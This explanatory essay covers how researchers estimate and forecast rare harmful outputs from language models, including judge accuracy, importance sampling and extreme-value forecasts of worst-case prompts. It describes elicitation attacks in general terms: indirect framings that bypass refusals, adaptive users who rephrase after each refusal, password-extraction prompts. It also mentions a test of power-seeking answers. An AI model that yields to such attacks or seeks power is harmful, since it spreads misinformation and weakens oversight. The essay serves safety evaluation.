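Model judges of misinformation are not nearly accurate enough to go unchecked. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that three model judges agreed with people more than 85% of the time in most languages, though less often in Igbo, on whether a model had complied with a request for misinformation. That is accurate enough to compare a compliance rate of 30% with one of 80%, but not to measure a rate of one in 10,000, because even 5% disagreement is 500 times that rate. *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026) found that model judges tended to agree with one another while flagging disinformation narratives more often than people did, so having several models vote may not remove the false alarms.

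### What it would take to measure convincing falsehoods

These studies estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request it usually refuses, not whether anyone would believe the text. StrongREJECT's judge rates how useful an answer is to a malicious user, and an answer can score 0.75 even if it includes warnings that a propagandist would have to delete. To estimate the probability of a convincing falsehood, researchers would also need to know how often these rare answers deceive readers. They could not safely take that figure from experiments on models that comply readily, because a model that complies once in 10,000 tries may give a less convincing answer when it does.

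The mathematics would hardly change if the harmful answer were convincing misinformation. Let $c(x)$ be the increase in the share of readers who believe a claim after reading the text $x$. Importance sampling can estimate the probability that the text makes a false claim and that $c(x)$ is at least some threshold $t$ if we replace $h(x)$ with a function that equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

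Measuring $c(x)$ takes the most work. Goldstein and colleagues' propaganda experiment had roughly 390 readers per article, which gave a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. Measuring the 250 harmful answers in the first example that precisely would take nearly 100,000 readings for a single prompt.

Like false alarms, random error from testing each text on too few readers would inflate the measured rate, because some texts would seem more persuasive than they are. Suppose that the texts raise belief by 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7, and that researchers want to know how often a text raises it by 48 points or more. If the effects follow a bell curve, the true rate is about three in 100,000. With 390 readers per text, the measured rate would be about eight in 100,000. With 40 readers per text, it would be nearly four in 1,000, or about 120 times the true rate.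 Because of this winner's curse, researchers would have to show the highest-scoring texts to new readers before counting them.

Using a model's score to guide the search could reduce the work. Dorman and colleagues distinguish the property researchers want to measure from the score they use to steer the search, which can be a substitute that is easier to compute. In Liu and colleagues' method, using a poor score to group the unfinished answers makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. Researchers could therefore use a flawed score to choose which answers to continue, as long as real readers supplied the final measurement.

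However, a substitute score helps little if it barely tracks readers' reactions. In a study by Kanaan and colleagues, people rated texts that a model judge had accepted only 0.29 points more trustworthy on a five-point scale than texts it had rejected. Researchers would have to develop a score that predicts changes in belief before using it to search for rare texts.

They would also have to choose the threshold $t$, which has no natural value. A rise of five points could matter in a close election, while a rise of 50 might be needed to start a panic. It would help to be able to change the threshold without repeating the sampling. Liu and colleagues tested this with toxic stories by lowering the threshold after sampling, which made the event about 6.6 times as common. Their three mixed versions, which group unfinished stories by the model's internal state before switching to the toxicity score,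 still gave estimates within about 2% of the reference value. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate that was 58% too low, because its copy specialised in the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted.

An estimate of how often a prompt produces convincing misinformation would apply only to particular readers. Someone who already half-believes a claim may accept a text that others would reject, so researchers would have to report the audience for each estimate as well as the model, prompt and sampling settings.

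Outsiders cannot apply most of these methods to the models that give the fewest harmful answers in tests. Importance sampling requires a less safe copy of the model and the original's token probabilities, which in practice means access to the model's parameters. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have this access to their own models, but independent researchers do not. Dorman and colleagues' method needs only generated text, so it could in principle work through a public interface that lets users regenerate the end of an answer. Even developers would find it harder to measure models that reason at length before answering, because the reasoning adds thousands of tokens to the calculation of each importance weight. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their formula to such models but have not tested it on them.

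## Forecasting the worst prompts from a small test

Even a perfect estimate of an elicitation probability covers only one prompt, and people will send a popular model billions of prompts that its developer never tested. Some of these may be far more likely to elicit misinformation than any prompt in the test. Researchers have therefore tried to use a small sample of prompts to predict how bad the worst prompt in a much larger set will be.

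*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a small-scale version of the problem. Wu and Hilton fed random strings of tokens to very small models, with one, two or four layers, and asked how often the next token would be one they had chosen. The models always gave their most probable token, so the input alone determined whether the chosen token appeared. The chosen tokens came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Wu and Hilton ran about four billion inputs to find the true rates, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

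Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that produced the token and correcting for the bias this introduced, gave the best estimates. Extrapolating from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs was less accurate but still better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), but ARC is more interested in extrapolation because it can work when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Parulekar and Liu report that searches often find no input that produces the rarest tokens.

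### From ten scores to a straight line

Jones and colleagues also extrapolate, but they use realistic requests to full-size models. They start by measuring the elicitation probability $p$ of every prompt in a test set, which shows how close the model came to failing even where it refused. They then convert each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

A higher probability always gives a higher score. One in a million scores −2.63, 50% scores 0.37 and 99% scores 4.6. The score can rise without limit while $p$ stays below 1, so extending a line through the scores never predicts a probability above 1.

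The next step uses only the ten highest scores. For each, the researchers estimate $S(\psi)$, the share of all prompts that would score higher. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out from a published chart that the estimate for the $i$-th highest of $m$ scores is $i/(m+1)$. With 1,000 test prompts, the highest score therefore stands for about one prompt in 1,000 and the tenth highest for about one in 100. The researchers fit a straight line to these ten points by least squares:

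$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

The slope $a$ is negative, since fewer prompts reach higher scores.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. Its central theorem concerns the largest of many independent draws. If the distribution of that maximum settles into a stable shape as the number of draws grows, the shape must belong to one of three families. In the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding a value $x$ is

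$$1-e^{-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}}\approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$$

when $x$ is large, with $\mu$ and $\beta$ setting the location and spread. The logarithm of this chance is $-x/\beta+\mu/\beta$, which is a straight line.

The theorem does not determine which family applies to a model's scores, or how many prompts are needed for the line to be a good approximation. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family by analogy with training, where a language model's error tends to fall as a power of the amount of computation. They reason that drawing more prompts and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation. This is a reasonable guess, but it needs to be tested by experiment.

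To forecast the worst of $n$ prompts, they find the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, written $Q_\psi(n)$. At that score $S=1/n$, and the logarithm of $1/n$ is $-\log n$, so

$$-\log n=a\,Q_\psi(n)+b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

The paper has $\log n-b$ instead, which does not follow from the line above it. Schwarzer and Niekum give the version with the plus sign. The minus sign is probably a misprint, since forecasts made with it would have been very inaccurate.

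Converting the score back into a probability gives

$$-\log Q_p(n)=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

where $Q_p(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. This is a power law. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor, which is below 1 because $a$ is negative.

### A worked example

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the one-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the one-in-1,000 prompt has a probability of one in 10,000. Then a tenfold increase in prompts reduces $-\log p$ by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend continues, each further tenfold increase reduces it by another third of its current value.

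| Number of prompts | $-\log p$ for the worst prompt | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.82 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.73 | 6.5% |
| 10,000,000 | 1.82 | 16% |

A tester who drew one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures. But the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 such prompts will work about once in 60 tries, or 1.7% of the time. In this example, $a$ is about −5.68 and $b$ is about −19.5. The misprinted formula would have given 99.6% instead.

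### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the fitted line to forecast three quantities. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ prompts, and its forecast is $Q_p(n)$, as in the table. This risk matters most for a user who can recognise a good prompt and reuse it.

The *behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Its forecast value is one divided by the number of prompts at which the line reaches that threshold. In the example, the line reaches 10% at about 2.6 million prompts, so about one prompt in 2.6 million would elicit the behaviour at least 10% of the time.

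The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of the $n$ prompts once. A simulation estimates it by drawing ordinary prompts from the test results and rare ones from the fitted line. The aggregate risk can be much higher than the worst-query risk because many small probabilities add up. If the line in the example holds throughout the tail and ordinary prompts contribute almost nothing, the aggregate risk is about 12% for 100,000 prompts and over 70% for a million, even though the worst prompt in the million probably produces a harmful answer only 6.5% of the time.

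A company worried about even one failure would therefore look at the aggregate risk. For misinformation, the worst-query risk is often more useful. One more false story among thousands may matter little, but a prompt that reliably produces false stories lets an operator make them in bulk.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concerned dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A Claude model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Jones and colleagues repeatedly split each set into a small test set of 100 to 1,000 prompts and a simulated deployment of 10,000 to 90,000. They ran the experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models from before safety training.

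For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the test scores. Ordinary prompts largely determine the shape of that curve, so it shows how much accuracy a forecast loses by ignoring how differently the tail behaves. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
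|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 2,000. The method usually works well, but its failures are large, and a developer with a single test set cannot tell whether their forecast is one of them.

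When the researchers forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, a figure Anthropic's summary also highlights. For each substance, 100,000 prompts are only enough for one test set and one deployment of those sizes, so the 86% is probably based on 76 forecasts, one for each combination of substance and model.

Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error, and they made up 34% of the line's forecasts of worst-query risk, compared with 72% of the bell curve's. According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the line leans towards overestimates partly because the highest test score is, on average, rarer than the one in $m+1$ that the method assumes. This tends to make the forecast too high when the line uses ten scores.

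Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, or of one key word in it, because software can calculate this without generating any answers. A model could word the same information in many other ways, so the true probability of eliciting it would be higher. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each prompt 100 or 500 times, and counted the answers that contained the key word. Their forecasts of worst-query risk for up to 10,000 prompts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the test set as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about 3.

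Estimating elicitation probabilities by counting harmful answers brings back the winner's curse. Suppose all 1,000 test prompts have a true probability of exactly 1% and the model answers each one 100 times. A few prompts will give five or six harmful answers by chance. The method would treat them as a real tail and forecast about 10% for the worst of 100,000 prompts, although the true probability is still 1%. Drawing new answers to the highest-scoring prompts would reveal the mistake. Angell and colleagues suggest basing such forecasts on their importance-sampling estimates, which would also reduce the noise.

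The method also worked on behaviour that did not involve an attacker. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed, for example, a desire for power. The straight-line forecast for the worst set of instructions was off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. But when they averaged or otherwise combined the results of ten questions, the bell curve was about as accurate.

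### When the line fails

In all these experiments, the test and deployment prompts came from the same source, so the forecast's main assumption was guaranteed to hold. The researchers acknowledge that real use could differ. Even when the assumption holds, the forecast can fail if the scores do not follow a straight line or if a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test.

If the true relationship is curved, a straight-line forecast becomes less accurate the further it extends. If the scores in the worked example followed a bell curve through the same two points, the worst of 100,000 prompts would have an elicitation probability of 0.7%, compared with 1.7% on the straight line. For a billion prompts, the bell curve gives 14% and the line 45%. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test set and expect the method to extend to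 billions of prompts. They may be right, but a slight curve would be hard to see in ten points that cover a single tenfold range.

If the test misses a kind of prompt, the forecast is usually too low. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an indirect framing that always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts could still be 1.7%. But about ten of those 100,000 prompts would succeed every time. This is a realistic worry, since Gemini refused all of Modi's direct health requests and complied with nearly all of the indirect ones.

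Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of user conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all 11 models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment size. At the size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true risk was between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

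These figures make the method look somewhat worse than it would in practice. The test sets had only 44 prompts, far fewer than the 1,000 in the best of the original experiments, and for each model the researchers reported the deployment size with the largest underestimate. Larger test sets still produced errors, however. On a similar measure for one small model, forecasts for ten times as many prompts as the test set were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. The direction of the error can therefore depend on which part of the tail the test reaches.

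### Different prompts after release

Ordinary changes in what people ask may have little effect on the accuracy of forecasts of average behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested such forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved. They then compared these predictions with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. For GPT-5.4, they estimate that using conversations from an earlier model would by itself have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5 in any of 20 categories. The largest forecast error, a factor of 21, came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product.

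This is reassuring about common failures but gives little information about the worst prompts. As Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out, a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. They also warn that their results do not show what happens when a new model's abilities change how people use it.

Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have arbitrarily different worst cases. Their proof adds a tiny share of very risky prompts to one set. A developer therefore cannot check the assumption just by confirming that typical test prompts resemble typical real ones.

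They also tested a deliberate mismatch between test and deployment prompts, using a model that had to keep a password secret when given prompts designed to extract it. When the test included only the mildest kind of prompt and the deployment included the others, the typical forecast error rose from a factor of about 60 to about 5,000.

A developer can adjust the forecast if they can put an upper bound on how much more common risky prompts are in real use than in the test. If risky prompts are at most 100 times as common, the forecast for 100,000 real prompts should use the line's value for ten million. In the worked example, this raises the worst-query risk from 1.7% to 16%. But the developer has to justify the bound of 100, and no such bound exists for a kind of prompt that the test could never have produced.

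### A user who learns from refusals

The forecast assumes that prompts are independent draws from a fixed population. A determined user who adapts to each refusal breaks this assumption more thoroughly. The user guesses what caused the refusal and changes the next prompt accordingly, so each attempt depends on the previous ones. The population of prompts then depends on the model, and a developer who fixes one weakness also changes what users try next.

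Learning from refusals can make the search much faster. If only one prompt in a billion works, someone drawing prompts at random would need about a billion attempts on average. If each refusal ruled out half of the remaining candidates, about 30 attempts would be enough, because $2^{30}$ is about a billion. Real refusals are much less informative, but even weak hints help a patient user. Yang and colleagues switched to another general style of request after each refusal, and in most cases they got a false medical statement within four rounds.

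A user who finds a prompt that works can also share it. Thousands of later queries may then contain nearly the same text, which the forecast can't account for because it assumes that prompts are independent. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they studied adversaries who do not adapt. They suggest repeating the forecast during deployment and using the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a warning signal. This would help with slow changes, but a new jailbreak could spread before the developer measures it.

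### What a developer can still learn

The forecast estimates what will happen when many people send prompts like those in the test. If it predicts that one of those prompts will work half the time, the developer has a problem even without a clever attacker, and can test more prompts of the same kind to check the forecast. A low forecast is less reassuring because it doesn't cover other kinds of prompts.

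Automated prompt search can find some of those other prompts. Typically, one model writes many requests, software scores how close each comes to producing the behaviour, and the search continues from the most promising ones. This is closer to what an adaptive user does. A failed search doesn't prove that no working prompt exists, because the search may have missed it.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that search alone also does not show how common the problem is. A search might find a prompt so strange that nobody would ever send it. The paper's method estimates the probability of extreme behaviour for a stated population of prompts. In tests of 12 models on prompts that cause excessive use of computing resources, the estimates varied substantially with both the model and the choice of population. A rate such as "one in a million prompts" is therefore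 hard to interpret unless researchers state the population it applies to.

The OpenAI study gives further evidence that hard prompts are a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use. The study compared two ways of predicting whether the rate of each kind of disallowed content would rise or fall. Among kinds whose rate changed by at least half, prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave predicted the direction correctly only 54% of the time, while replaying a random sample of ordinary conversations did so 92% of the time. Both tests are useful, but a company should not treat the failure rate on its hardest prompts as a forecast of the failure rate in public use.

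Forecasts and searches can support each other. Jones and colleagues used short trials to forecast whether a fixed budget would be better spent on a cheap model writing many prompts or an expensive one writing fewer. The forecast was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. This rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. Wu and Hilton note that a search can serve as importance sampling if researchers can calculate the weights, though this is hard when another language model has rewritten the prompt many times.

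Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They train it on many simulated pairs of small tests and large deployments, penalising it when a line fitted to the test scores fails to predict the worst deployment scores. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic WildChat prompts, their early training runs ruined the models' replies, but a gentler version left the replies normal and cut the error by a factor of about three. The largest model they trained had eight billion parameters. The method can prepare a model for a change in prompts only if the developer can simulate that change during training, so it does not help when a user invents a new kind of prompt.

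### Persuasive falsehoods

These forecasts covered behaviours such as giving dangerous technical information, choosing a power-seeking answer, starting with an offensive word and revealing a password. Software can check for most of these behaviours almost instantly. None of the forecasts concerned persuasive falsehoods, which are harder to check for because a false news story can take many forms and whether it convinces anyone depends on the reader.

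The method would be easiest to adapt to short, specific falsehoods. A wrong polling date is a few tokens long, so someone with access to the model's probabilities could calculate how likely the model is to write it in response to each of thousands of prompts. This would forecast how often the model produces the wrong date, but not how many voters would believe it.

The method would be most informative for models that rarely fail, such as the versions of ChatGPT and Claude that passed all 90 of Modi's health requests. But Modi took only one answer to each request, which is too few to estimate elicitation probabilities and rank them. Testers would need either thousands of answers per prompt or importance sampling, and would still have to include the indirect styles of request that a propagandist is likely to try.
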